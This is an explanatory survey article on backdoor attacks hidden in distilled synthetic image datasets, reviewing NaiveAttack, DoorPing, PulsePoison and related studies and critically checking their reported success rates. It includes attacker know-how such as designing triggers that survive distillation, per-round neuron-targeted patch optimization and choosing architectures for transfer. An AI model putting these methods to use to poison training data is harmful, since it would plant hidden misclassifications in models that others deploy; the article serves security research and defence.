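# Backdoor attacks hidden in distilled synthetic datasets

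## What distilled datasets and backdoors are

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, is a family of machine-learning methods that compress a large training set (the source data) into a small synthetic one (the distilled set). The aim is for a model trained on the distilled set, called the downstream model, to perform nearly as well as one trained on the source data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the distilled set often holds only one, ten or fifty images per class. Distillation is attractive because storing, sending and training on a few hundred images takes little storage, bandwidth and computation.

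A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model classifies ordinary inputs normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with training data. A distilled dataset is training data that often comes from someone else, and its images may not look like anything recognizable, so the recipient has good reason to wonder whether it hides a backdoor.

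### How distillation works

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the error falls. Distillation makes the images adjustable as well, which puts one optimization inside another. The inner one trains a network on the synthetic images. The outer one measures that network's error on real images and shifts the synthetic pixels in whatever direction lowers it. Then the cycle starts again. With S for the distilled set, D for the source data and θ for the network's weights:

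S* = arg min over S of L_D(θ_S), where θ_S = arg min over θ of L_S(θ)

L_S is the error on the synthetic images and L_D is the error on the real ones. The outer step takes the most computation because a pixel affects L_D through the entire inner training.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, introduced the idea and kept the inner training very short. In the simplest version it is a single gradient step, θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L_S(θ₀), and the method learns the step size η along with the pixels. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, ten synthetic images raised a network's accuracy from 13% to 94%, against 99% for full training, but the network started from the exact weights used during distillation. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes that is used throughout the backdoor experiments. With 100 synthetic images,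 accuracy was 54.0% from known starting weights and 36.8% from random ones. Both figures were well above the 21.3% from 100 randomly chosen real photographs, but well below the roughly 80% from full training. Later papers have sometimes given the method higher figures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, credit it with 64.6% on CIFAR-10. That figure does not appear in the 2018 paper, and it matches the accuracy of a backdoored model in their own experiments.

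Gradient matching avoids differentiating through a whole training run. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) take a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic images from the same class, and compute the gradient for each, which is the direction in which training would push the network's weights. They adjust the synthetic pixels until the two gradients point the same way, train the network a little further on the synthetic images, and compare again. If the gradients agree at every step, training on the distilled set changes the weights in roughly the same way as training on the real data. The procedure restarts many times from new random weights so that the images also work for networks not used in the distillation. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the distilled images reached 44.9% accuracy with ten images per class and 53.9% with fifty, compared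 with 84.8% for the full set.

Distribution matching skips the inner training. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass the real and synthetic images of a class through a network with random, untrained weights and average the features of each set. They adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the two averages closer, then repeat with a new random network. Skipping the training made the method about 45 times faster than the best earlier one, which needed 15 hours on a graphics processor to make 500 CIFAR-10 images. The two approaches are related, since Zhao and Bilen show that, in a network's last layer, the gradient for a single class is a weighted average of features, with more weight on the images that the network gets wrong. If a class contains images with a backdoor trigger, the class average includes them too.

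Other families of distillation methods include trajectory matching, which compares whole training paths instead of single steps, and kernel inducing points (KIP), which replaces the network with a kernel regression that has a closed-form solution. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025), a survey of the field, still lists two basic weaknesses: performance falls sharply on very large datasets such as ImageNet-1K, and a set distilled with one network architecture often works less well for another.

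Dataset distillation shrinks the training data rather than the model. It is different from knowledge distillation, which transfers what a large "teacher" model has learned into a smaller "student" model.

Distilled images often look like noise because their pixels are optimized only for how well they train a network, though how noisy they look depends on the method and the resolution. Wang and colleagues found that images made for one fixed set of starting weights resemble random noise because they encode those weights as well as the data, whereas images made for random starting weights show recognizable ships and cars. The one-per-class images of Zhao and colleagues look like prototypes of their classes. At high resolution, *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (2023) describes noise-like, unrealistic patterns in the output of two-level methods. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained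 Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) and *DIVER* (2026) trace such patterns largely to overfitting, in which the images pick up fine detail that is useful only to the network that helped to make them.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out the basic threat in *BadNets*. Their example is a traffic-sign classifier that labels signs correctly, except that it labels a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A user who hires someone else to train a model, or downloads a trained one, will normally test it on held-out images and reject it if the accuracy is poor. A backdoored model can pass this test because the user's images do not carry the sticker.

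In the usual version of the attack, the attacker takes some training images, lays the trigger over them and changes their labels to the target class, the class that triggered inputs are meant to end up in. Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, write the operation as

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·T, with the label changed to y_T

where x is the original image, T the trigger and y_T the target class. The mask m is a map of the same size as the image that says where, and how opaquely, the trigger covers it. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel.

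Suppose a pixel in a photograph of a truck has a value of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the trigger at that spot is white, so T = 1. If m = 0, the pixel stays at 0.4. If m = 1, it becomes 1, and the trigger completely hides the truck at that spot. If m = 0.3, it becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58, a somewhat lighter grey through which the truck still shows. In all three cases, the label changes from "truck" to, say, "airplane". Liu and colleagues use an opaque two-by-two patch in the bottom right corner, which covers 4 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Chung and colleagues also test a mask of 0.3 over the entire image. Some later triggers do not fit the formula because a separate network computes a different perturbation for each image.

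The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the downstream model assigns to the target class. Clean test accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A model that assigns every input to the target class has a perfect attack success rate, but nobody would deploy it because its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. Good clean accuracy isn't enough either, since a model with no backdoor can have it too. The attacker therefore needs both a high success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on an untampered distilled set. A recipient who expects about 45% accuracy from a distilled CIFAR-10 set would find it hard to notice a loss of two or three points.

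Clean accuracy also distinguishes a backdoor from cruder sabotage. In 2018, Wang and colleagues showed that distillation can produce malicious images that make a good classifier mistake one chosen category for another after a single training step. That attack has no trigger, so the errors appear on ordinary inputs, and checking the accuracy for each class would expose them.

Readers also need a third number, the success rate of the same trigger on a clean model, which papers do not always report beside the other two. Liu and colleagues put the trigger on every test image, including the one in ten that already belongs to the target class in a balanced ten-class test set. A perfect classifier unaffected by the trigger would therefore score 10%. Their clean models scored between 4.2% and 12.0% across datasets and networks. This baseline matters even more when the attacker has optimized the trigger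 against a network, since some patterns also fool clean models. Gu and colleagues regard that as a separate problem, a bug in a model that nobody has tampered with. If a trigger worked equally well on clean models, a high success rate would not be evidence of a backdoor in the distilled set.

### Why ordinary poisoning fails on a tiny set

The obvious way to attack a distilled set is to poison some of its images, as attackers do with any training set. The poisoning ratio, the share of training images that carry the trigger and the target label, is commonly 1%. At that ratio, an attacker would poison 500 of the 50,000 images in the full CIFAR-10 training set, but only one of the 100 images in a distilled set with ten images per class.

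Liu and colleagues tried this. They took a 100-image set distilled from CIFAR-10 by the 2018 method, poisoned one image and trained a small convolutional network on the result. The attack success rate was 0.152, only about three points above the highest rate they measured on clean models. Clean test accuracy was 0.405, compared with about 0.48 in the same paper for networks of the same type trained on sets from the same method and dataset but backdoored by other means. If the set-ups are comparable, the attack barely worked and lowered accuracy by about seven points.

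This is probably because one example is too few for a network to single out the trigger. When 500 different photographs share a corner patch and a label, the patch is the only thing they have in common, so the network can learn to associate it with the label. With a single image, the network can learn the label from any other feature instead. The trigger must also work on real photographs, which look quite different from the synthetic image. Liu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. They also object that a person can easily look through 100 images, although this helps only if the patch would stand out.

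The test covers only one ratio, one dataset and one distillation method, so it does not prove that small sets are safe. An attacker who controls the whole set could also poison more than 1% of it, or change the other 99 images. But the test does show that an attacker cannot simply stamp a trigger on a distilled image and expect the usual result, so the trigger has to get into the images some other way.

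### Where an attacker can enter

The earliest opportunity for an attack is the source data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the real images, changes their labels, and lets an unmodified distillation method compress the whole dataset. In principle, the attacker only needs to alter or contribute a small part of the source data and needs no control over the distillation, so the attack is plausible wherever a dataset has many contributors. It also gives the attacker the least influence over the outcome because, as Chung and colleagues point out, distillation can dilute a badly designed trigger until it no longer works. In practice, the experiments tend to assume a stronger attacker who both poisons the source data and carries out the distillation.

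An attacker inside the distillation process can do more, such as changing the trigger while the synthetic images are being made. The attacker needs the source data, the computing power to distil it, and a victim who accepts the result. Liu and colleagues imagine a malicious service provider who is either paid to distil a dataset the victim uploads or sells a small distilled dataset to a victim who can't afford the full one, which has millions of images. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation between collaborators, where one party has a good dataset but shares only a condensed version to protect privacy or save bandwidth. Its attacker does not know which architecture the recipient will use, whereas in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues the downstream model has the same architecture as the distillation model.

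The commercial version of this threat depends on a market for distillation services that Liu and colleagues expect but do not document, though it closely resembles the outsourced training that worried Gu and colleagues. A client who uploaded the source data is less exposed than a buyer or collaborator who never saw it, because the client still has the originals and can compare the downstream model with one trained on them.

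In *Dark Distillation*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) reject both of these starting points as unrealistic. They argue that dataset owners are unlikely to sabotage their own data. Their attacker is an outsider who intercepts a clean distilled set on its way to users, alters it and passes it on. This attacker has no source data and does not know how the owner made the set, but must be able to replace the copy that users receive. The argument about owners is reasonable for a laboratory that distils data for its own use, but weaker for a hired service, which does not own the data, or a seller who might profit from control over a customer's model. Interception is believable. Gu and colleagues surveyed how people obtained pre-trained models and found that an attacker could often have substituted a backdoored one. Interception is also the easiest of these routes to block. If the owner publishes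 a cryptographic checksum through a separate channel, users can detect any later change to the file, though a checksum does not help if the backdoor was already there when the owner computed it.

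## Triggers added to the source data before distillation

An attacker who poisons only the source data depends on the distillation algorithm to preserve the trigger, but several papers state that the algorithm tends not to.

### The claim that distillation removes backdoors

Chung and colleagues write in their abstract that recent studies have shown distillation can counteract backdoors in the original training data. If this were generally true, distilling a suspect dataset would clean it. However, they cite no such study anywhere in the paper. In their introduction, they make the weaker claim that distillation can dilute badly designed triggers, and they cite Liu and colleagues as evidence that a backdoor can survive distillation.

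In *Dark Distillation*, Yang, Yan and colleagues also write that the prevailing belief is that distilled datasets are secure. Their only reference for this is a paper by Liu and colleagues, who set out to attack distilled sets and succeeded. Liu and colleagues also report a failed attempt to poison a finished distilled set, but that doesn't show whether distillation removes a trigger already in the source data. *Poisoned Distillation*, a later version of *Dark Distillation*, repeats the claim that distilled datasets are resistant. In their survey, Liu and Du take the opposite view, that hidden triggers can cause targeted errors even after distillation.

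None of these papers cites a study that tested distillation as a way to remove backdoors. The closest thing to such a test is the poor performance of NaiveAttack, the weaker of the two main attacks that Liu and colleagues tried.

The claim is still plausible, for three reasons. A distilled set has very few images, so it may not have enough capacity to store the trigger. The optimization also changes pixels in whatever way lowers the error most, and if 1% of the source images carry the trigger, learning it can correct at most 1% of the examples. A small patch on a few images may also be indistinguishable from noise during optimization. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that compression and noise explain NaiveAttack's failures.

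A rough calculation shows how faint the signal can be. Suppose an attacker stamps a white patch on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, chosen at random, and relabels them all as airplanes. About 50 of them were airplanes already, so the airplane class grows from 5,000 to about 5,450 images, and about 9% of these carry the patch. For a method that matches class averages, the new target is

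μ_poisoned ≈ 0.91 μ_airplane + 0.09 μ_triggered

where each μ is an average of image features. Much of the difference between the two averages has nothing to do with the patch, because most of the triggered images show frogs, trucks and other things that are not airplanes. If the features were simply pixel values, a corner pixel with an average brightness of 0.4 would rise to only about 0.45. On the other hand, the attacker shows the model a fully white patch at test time, which is a much stronger signal than the one in the average. The arithmetic therefore makes dilution easy to believe without settling whether the backdoor will work.

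### NaiveAttack

In NaiveAttack, Liu and colleagues poison the source data in the usual way, with their two-by-two white corner patch on 1% of the images, and then run an unmodified distillation algorithm. They tested it on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), STL10 (photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers), with every image resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They distilled each dataset to ten images per class with both the original 2018 method and gradient matching, using AlexNet and a small convolutional network (ConvNet). The attack success rates below are averages over ten runs.

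| Source data | Original method, AlexNet | Original method, ConvNet | Gradient matching, AlexNet | Gradient matching, ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.105 | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| STL10 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| SVHN | 0.797 | 0.712 | 0.333 | 0.430 |

Five of the sixteen results are clearly above the clean-model range of 0.042 to 0.120. The other eleven, between 0.093 and 0.136, are at best evidence of a very weak backdoor. Liu and colleagues conclude that NaiveAttack "generally performs well" but fails in some settings. Their numbers better fit the conclusion that it usually fails and works mainly on SVHN.

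Even some of the successful attacks were unreliable. The two SVHN results with gradient matching varied greatly from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.270 and 0.187. The ConvNet in that experiment also classified only 21.5% of ordinary digits correctly, so few people would deploy it. The 0.692 result on CIFAR-10 is more worrying. Clean test accuracy was 0.646, against 0.649 for a clean model, so accuracy would give the recipient no reason to suspect a backdoor.

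On CIFAR-100, the attack had a success rate of 0.128 when the original method was used with AlexNet. This was about nine times the clean model's 0.014, but still low. In the other three combinations of method and network, the attack did no better than the clean baseline.

In these failures, the distilled images apparently never took in the trigger patch, so "washing out" is not quite the right description. The distillation starts from random images, which contain no trigger to remove. On CIFAR-10 with gradient matching and the ConvNet, the attack success rate stayed at around 0.100 throughout the distillation, while clean accuracy rose from 0.254 to 0.320 as the images took in information about the classes. Liu and colleagues did see a decline with another kind of trigger, which they optimized against the network once and then left unchanged. Its success rate fell sharply after several epochs,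 which is part of the case for DoorPing, their attack that keeps adjusting the trigger during distillation.

It is unclear how much of the failure distillation caused, because Liu and colleagues do not report how well the same 2×2 patch works when a model trains directly on the poisoned source data. Chung and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after measurement, using a faint white overlay across the whole image as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 95.5% for a ConvNet trained on the full poisoned data and 75.9% after KIP distilled the data to 100 images. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, it fell from 99.4% to 62.7% with 430 distilled images. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure in each pair comes from kernel regression instead of a ConvNet, but it suggests that distillation can weaken a fixed trigger considerably while leaving most of its effect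 in place.

### Patch size and poisoning ratio

Slightly enlarging the trigger patch can turn a failed attack into a strong one. On Fashion-MNIST, with the original method and AlexNet, Liu and colleagues achieved a success rate of 0.103 with a 2×2-pixel patch, 0.729 with a 3×3 patch and 0.929 with a 4×4 patch. The 4×4 patch still covers only 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels. Clean accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.833 and then to 0.809, a total loss of almost six percentage points, which a careful recipient might notice.

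But the effect depends heavily on the distillation method. With gradient matching, the same enlargement on Fashion-MNIST raised the success rate only from 0.118 to 0.124 for AlexNet and from 0.102 to 0.110 for the ConvNet. The 4×4 patch had a higher success rate than the 2×2 patch in all sixteen combinations, but in nine of them its rate was still no more than 0.167.

A larger trigger does not always reduce accuracy either. With the original method and the ConvNet, attack success on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0.126 to 0.560 while accuracy barely changed, from 0.803 to 0.800. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe a general trade-off. They correlated patch size with clean accuracy for each combination of attack, dataset, method and network, and 23 of the 32 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.370. This is weak evidence because each correlation uses only three patch sizes. Chung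 and colleagues found no such trade-off with KIP. On CIFAR-10 with 100 distilled images, clean accuracy stayed between 41.5% and 41.8% whether the white patch was 2×2 or filled the image. They explain the benefit of a larger trigger through the generalization gap, a part of their kernel theory.

A higher poisoning ratio also makes the attack more successful, but the ratio may have to be very high. On STL10 with the original method, Liu and colleagues found that the success rate stayed between 0.136 and 0.175 as the ratio rose from 1% to 5%. It increased from 10% onwards and reached 0.990 at 50%, the highest ratio they tested. (They attribute these results to AlexNet, but 0.136 is the ConvNet's score at 1% in their other results, so the label may be wrong.) Clean accuracy generally declines as the ratio rises. A service that controls the whole dataset can still poison half of it, but someone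 who contributes only a small share of a public dataset can't.

The number of triggered images may matter as well as their share. When Liu and colleagues distilled only 20% of the source data, which at a fixed ratio contains a fifth as many triggered images, both of the attacks they tested did relatively poorly. A low count might also help explain why STL10 was so resistant, since its 13,000 labelled images include at most 130 triggered ones at a 1% ratio, compared with more than 700 for SVHN. But it does not explain the result for Fashion-MNIST, where about 600 triggered images produced almost no effect with the smallest patch.

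### The number of distilled images

Results on SVHN show that a very small distilled set can carry a backdoor, so a shortage of images does not by itself eliminate the trigger. With the original method and one image per class, or ten images in all, NaiveAttack reached a success rate of 0.577 with AlexNet and 0.612 with the ConvNet. It also reached 0.692 on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, but that result needs some caution because Liu and colleagues report exactly the same success rate and the same clean accuracy, 0.646, for one and for ten images per class. The match may be a coincidence, but one would expect ten times as many images to make some difference.

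More images per class help the attack in some cases. On SVHN with gradient matching and the ConvNet, attack success rose from 0.090 to 0.430 and then 0.851 as the set grew from one to ten to fifty images per class. Clean accuracy also rose, from 0.113 to 0.480, so the model learned the digits and the trigger together. The smaller sets may have lacked the capacity to hold both. But on CIFAR-10, going from ten to fifty images per class raised the ConvNet's accuracy from 0.310 to 0.380 and left attack success at 0.117, within the range for clean models. The extra images added information about the classes but apparently none about the trigger.

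Later distillation methods give similarly mixed results. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang and colleagues tested simple-trigger, a fixed trigger from Chung and colleagues, with fifty images per class. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 0.590 with distribution matching, 0.657 with gradient matching and 0.674 with DataDAM, a method that matches the regions of an image to which a network responds. With IDM, an improved version of distribution matching, the rate was only 0.142, although IDM gave the most accurate downstream models of the four. A simple lack of capacity does not easily explain this low rate, because the IDM set preserved the most information about the classes.

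On the other datasets, simple-trigger mostly scored between 0.05 and 0.19. On SVHN with gradient matching, it scored 0.100, whereas the small white patch of Liu and colleagues had scored 0.851 with the same method and number of images. On CIFAR-10, simple-trigger scored higher, at 0.657 compared with 0.117 for the patch. The two papers used different triggers and set-ups, and neither explains the reversal. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the dataset and the distillation method whether a given fixed trigger will survive.

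The choice of trigger matters. Yang and colleagues also add their own trigger to source images before distillation, and it scored at least 0.973 in all twenty combinations of dataset and method in the same comparison. A separate network computes this trigger for each image and learns to fool a classifier, so the score does not purely measure what survived distillation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they need a relatively high poisoning ratio. Even so, relying on distillation to clean the data would be unwise.

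### The downstream model

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which model is trained on the distilled set. Chung and colleagues ran what is essentially NaiveAttack with KIP as the distillation method. They tested a 2×2 white patch on CIFAR-10, using the same kernel model as in the distillation, and got a success rate of 65.7% with 100 distilled images and 82.4% with 500. Those rates are far higher than most of NaiveAttack's, but the poisoning may have been much heavier. The pseudocode, as printed, draws equal numbers of clean and triggered images at each step, so half the images are triggered. It also lists a mixing ratio without giving a value.

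When they trained a ResNet, a common deep image classifier, on the same kinds of distilled set, the success rates were only 14.0% and 25.7%. Poor transfer in general may explain part of this, since clean accuracy also fell, from about 42% to 23% for the smaller set. It can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also failed on traffic signs, where clean accuracy didn't fall. With 2,150 distilled images, the ResNet classified 72.2% of ordinary signs correctly, slightly more than the kernel model's 70.9%, but the success rate of the patch dropped from 76.8% to 1.0%.

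This helps recipients who use a different architecture, though only for this small patch. It also means that a low success rate on one downstream model does not prove the distilled set is clean, since another model trained on the same images may still learn the backdoor.

### PulsePoison Backdoor

An attacker who can alter only the source data might do better with a less crude trigger than a small opaque patch. Li, Zhu and Le (2026), writing in the *International Journal of Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a design called PulsePoison Backdoor for an attacker who controls the original training data but cannot interfere with the distillation. They argue that existing attacks often fail in this situation because distillation either removes the trigger or makes it obvious. A trigger that survives too well may show up in the distilled images, where a recipient could see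 it.

Their trigger is Gaussian pulse noise, which they add to the luminance channel of clean images. Luminance is the brightness part of an image, stored separately from its colour. The addition is linear, so if Y is the original brightness and P the pattern, the new brightness is in essence

Y' = Y + P

NaiveAttack overwrites four pixels, whereas adding a weak pattern to the brightness leaves the picture largely intact and does not directly alter its colours. The attacker then passes on the altered source data and does not intervene in the distillation.

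Li and colleagues report high attack success with negligible loss of ordinary accuracy on standard datasets and distillation methods. They also report that the trigger looks harmless before and after distillation, and that the attack withstands common defences based on data enhancement and is stealthier and more robust than existing attacks. If these results hold up, they matter more than another successful attack by someone who runs the whole distillation, because someone who only contributes data could carry out this one. However, their abstract gives no figures, and NaiveAttack shows how much the figures matter. A convincing case would need the success rate of the same trigger on clean models, a poisoning ratio that an outside contributor could achieve, and results for more than one distillation method and downstream architecture.

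## Triggers optimized during distillation

An attacker who runs the distillation can keep changing the trigger while the synthetic images are being made, rather than choosing one in advance that may not survive the process. DoorPing, the stronger of the two main attacks that Liu and colleagues tried, works this way. It succeeded almost perfectly in most of the settings where NaiveAttack had failed, although researchers who later reran it got much less consistent results.

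### How DoorPing works

DoorPing adds two steps to ordinary distillation, between training the network and adjusting the synthetic images. It starts from random synthetic images and a random two-by-two patch in the bottom right corner. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A newly initialized network trains on the current synthetic images.
2. The attacker picks a neuron in the network's penultimate layer and adjusts the pixels of the patch until the patch excites that neuron strongly.
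3. The attacker lays the new patch over a random 1% of the source images and changes their labels to the target class.
4. The distillation method updates the synthetic images in its usual way, using this poisoned source data.

The last layer calculates a score for each class from the features in the penultimate layer, so strongly exciting a neuron in the penultimate layer can change the model's answer. Liu and colleagues rank these neurons by the total weight of their connections and use only the top one. Using more neurons made the attack slower and eventually much weaker. On CIFAR-10 with the original distillation method and AlexNet, the success rate was 0.999 with one neuron, 1.000 with two, 0.665 with five and 0.440 with ten. They attribute the decline to extra neurons whose connections are too weak to make them worth exciting.

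The time per round rose from 15 seconds with one neuron to 602 seconds with ten. Over the 400 rounds of a full distillation, this adds up to less than two hours with one neuron and almost three days with ten. Chung and colleagues criticize DoorPing for taking a long time to generate its triggers, but that time seems bearable with a single neuron and a small dataset. They also criticize it for having no theory to explain why its trigger survives.

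In step 2, the attacker looks for a patch that excites an influential neuron, whichever class that neuron favours. The patch's connection to the target class has to come from the relabelled images in step 3, through the synthetic images.

### The printed loss function

To adjust the patch, Liu and colleagues feed it to the network and minimize

L = MSE(out, α·out)

where "out" is the activation of the chosen neuron, α is 10 and MSE is the mean squared error. They want to magnify the activation, but the formula as printed does the opposite. With a single neuron whose activation is a, the loss is (a − 10a)² = 81a², which is smallest when a = 0.

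The formula works as intended only if the optimizer treats the second term as a fixed target. Suppose the activation is 2, which makes the target 20 and the loss (2 − 20)² = 324. If the target stays at 20, increasing the activation to 3 reduces the loss to 289, so the optimizer keeps raising the activation. If the target moves with the activation, the same change increases the loss to (3 − 30)² = 729, so the optimizer lowers the activation towards zero.

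The attacker stops adjusting the patch once the loss falls below 0.5, or after 10,000 steps. This loss threshold makes sense if the program calculates the target once at the start of each round, because the loss then shrinks as the activation approaches ten times its initial value. If the program calculated a new target at every step and held it fixed only for that step, the loss would grow with the activation and never fall below the threshold. The printed algorithm recalculates the output at every step, so it does not match the more sensible reading. The text does not resolve this, because it describes a trigger that reaches the threshold as good enough, but then describes a loss below the threshold as a sign of a less effective trigger.

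Earlier backdoor attacks used a constant target of 100, as does a less visible variant of DoorPing in the same paper. Liu and colleagues prefer a multiple of the neuron's output because a constant has no effect on a neuron whose output is already close to 100. Their argument also assumes that the target stays fixed. A multiple would not work for a neuron whose output starts at zero, because its target would also be zero. Raising the multiplier α from 10 to 50 or 100 made little difference, because most success rates were already close to 1.

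### Why a moving trigger survives

The earlier dilution calculation, in which about 9% of the images labelled as airplanes carry the patch, shows what DoorPing gains. Suppose the chosen neuron has an average activation of 1 on ordinary airplane images. If the patch does not affect the neuron, the average for the class stays near 1. If the patch raises the activation to 10, the average becomes

0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.81

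The patch covers only four pixels on a small share of the images, but it now nearly doubles one of the features that the synthetic images have to reproduce. These numbers are illustrative, and a patch may activate the neuron less on a photograph than on its own.

A patch optimized once would lose this advantage. Each round starts with a new network trained on slightly different synthetic images, so a pattern that activates an influential neuron in one round may do nothing in the next. This would explain why the success rate of such a patch fell sharply after several rounds. DoorPing finds a new pattern each round, which keeps the signal strong as the synthetic images change.

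### Success rates and their limits

In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, DoorPing's success rate was at least 0.970 in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset, method and network, which were the same ones used to test NaiveAttack. The other two combinations both used gradient matching with AlexNet. Their success rates were 0.811 on STL10 and 0.693 on SVHN, and both varied considerably from run to run. The abstract's claim that the success rate is close to 1.0 in all cases is therefore nearly right for this experiment.

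The attack usually reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with the original method and AlexNet, clean test accuracy was 0.635, compared with 0.649 for a clean model. DoorPing's success rate was also above 0.900 on CIFAR-100 in every combination, and with the original method it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On SVHN with gradient matching and the ConvNet, the success rate was 1.000, but the model recognized only 20.3% of ordinary digits, so the perfect success rate does not indicate a threat.

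The two weak results both rose to 1.000 at the highest poisoning ratios. They also rose to 0.984 and 0.805 when the patch was enlarged to 4×4 pixels, and to 0.861 and 0.979 with fifty images per class. An attack that otherwise worked could fail when source data was scarce. On STL10 with the original method and AlexNet, the success rate was 0.999 with all the source images but only 0.235 with a fifth of them. With that fifth, a 1% poisoning ratio would amount to at most 26 triggered images.

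DoorPing failed with gradient matching and one image per class. Its success rates in the eight combinations of dataset and network were between 0.091 and 0.284, about the same as NaiveAttack's. With the original distillation method, also at one image per class, its success rate was at least 0.997 in all eight combinations. A single image can therefore hold the backdoor, and the problem must lie in how gradient matching produces that image. Liu and colleagues suggest that one image cannot reproduce the gradients of a whole class. On SVHN, the downstream models also failed to learn the digits, with an accuracy of only 11.1%. But on Fashion-MNIST they classified about 54% of the clothes correctly and the trigger had little effect, so the distilled images carried some information about the classes but not the backdoor.

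These failures with one image per class also suggest that an optimized patch does not fool networks by itself, since the attacker optimized those patches in the same way and the downstream models mostly ignored them. Liu and colleagues report low success rates on clean models, but they do not specify whether they used the white patch or DoorPing's optimized one.

### Different downstream architectures

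A real attacker may not know what type of network the recipient will train. Liu and colleagues therefore also distilled each dataset with either AlexNet or the ConvNet, then trained the other network and VGG11, a deeper convolutional network, on the result. Across the 32 transfers, 16 for each distillation method, the success rate was above 0.99 in 13 and no higher than 0.500 in the other 19.

With the original distillation method, 14 of the 16 transfers failed, but the distilled sets also produced models so inaccurate that a recipient would have discarded them. Clean accuracy was mostly between 9% and 22%. The two apparent successes, both on STL10, came from models with accuracies of only 12.0% and 21.6%.

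Some of the other scores look like accidents. On CIFAR-10, VGG11 models trained on sets distilled with the ConvNet had a mean success rate of 0.200, with a standard deviation of 0.400, and a clean accuracy of 10.4%. Ten runs produce exactly this mean and deviation if two score 1 and eight score 0. With accuracy that low, each model was probably assigning almost every image to a single class, which happened to be the target class in two runs, so the scores of 1 would have nothing to do with the patch.

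Gradient matching gives a more useful test because its distilled sets transfer better. When sets were distilled with the ConvNet, the backdoor had a success rate of 1.000 in both AlexNet and VGG11 on all four datasets. When sets were distilled with AlexNet, it had a high success rate in VGG11 on three datasets, but only 0.017 to 0.321 in the ConvNet. On Fashion-MNIST, the ConvNet trained on an AlexNet set classified 68.1% of ordinary images correctly, but the backdoor's success rate was 0.235, so the network learned the task but mostly missed the backdoor.

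Liu and colleagues say the two methods differ because gradient matching is less tied to a particular model. This fits the overall pattern, but it does not explain why backdoors transfer from the ConvNet to AlexNet and not the other way. An attacker who doesn't know the recipient's architecture would do best to distil with gradient matching and the ConvNet. Training an unusual architecture gives the recipient some protection, but not reliably.

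### Triggers from earlier rounds

DoorPing produces a new patch in every round, and the attacker can keep them all. Liu and colleagues call this series the trigger trajectory. When they trained downstream models on the finished distilled set, the old patches worked about as well as the final one. On CIFAR-10 with the original method and AlexNet, patches from the first ten rounds had a success rate of 1.000 on a model trained on images from round 400.

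This is surprising at first, because the patch was updated to solve the problem that old patches stop working. The two findings can both be true if the synthetic images accumulate the effects of the whole series of patches. Each update slightly changes the existing images instead of replacing them, so they may retain the effects of earlier patches. When a patch is optimized only once, no later patches follow to maintain the association.

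The patches may also be more alike than the name "trajectory" suggests. They all occupy the same four pixels, which hold twelve numbers in a colour image, and each round starts from the previous patch. The model may have learned a broad rule, such as "any strong, unusual colour in this corner means airplane", rather than separate patterns. Testing random patches in the same corner would show which it learned, but Liu and colleagues do not describe such a test.

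A defender who discovers one working trigger still has others to find. The attacker can also choose a trigger patch that succeeds less often but that a detector is less likely to catch.

### Two reruns with weaker results

Two later groups used DoorPing as a baseline for their own attacks. Researchers usually have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, so a poor result for DoorPing may be due as much to poor tuning as to weaknesses in the attack.

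Chung and colleagues report a success rate of 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points on CIFAR-10 with 100 distilled images, and 90% with a deviation of 30 points on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, with 430 images. Both deviations are the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 with those means, √(80 × 20) = 40 and √(90 × 10) = 30, assuming the formula that divides by the number of runs. A deviation reaches this maximum only if every score is either 0 or 100. Ten runs with eight complete successes and two complete failures would give exactly the CIFAR-10 result, and nine successes with one failure would give the GTSRB result. Three runs, the number that Chung and colleagues specify for their own attacks, could not produce either result.

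The averages therefore combine runs in which the attack worked perfectly with runs in which it failed completely. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.35% and varied by less than half a point, so the models in the failed runs handled ordinary images as usual. A success rate of exactly zero is strange for a model this inaccurate, because even if the patch had no effect, the model would misclassify at least a few images as the target class. The patch may instead have moved every image into some other class. That could happen if the chosen neuron favoured the wrong class and the relabelled images failed to correct it, since the loss for the patch does not include the target class.

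The gap between the two papers is too large to be chance, so something in the implementation or the settings must differ. Liu and colleagues also ran each experiment ten times, and a single complete failure would have kept the average at or below 0.9. The 14 combinations that scored 0.970 or more therefore had no complete failures in 140 runs. If one run in five failed, the probability of that would be practically zero.

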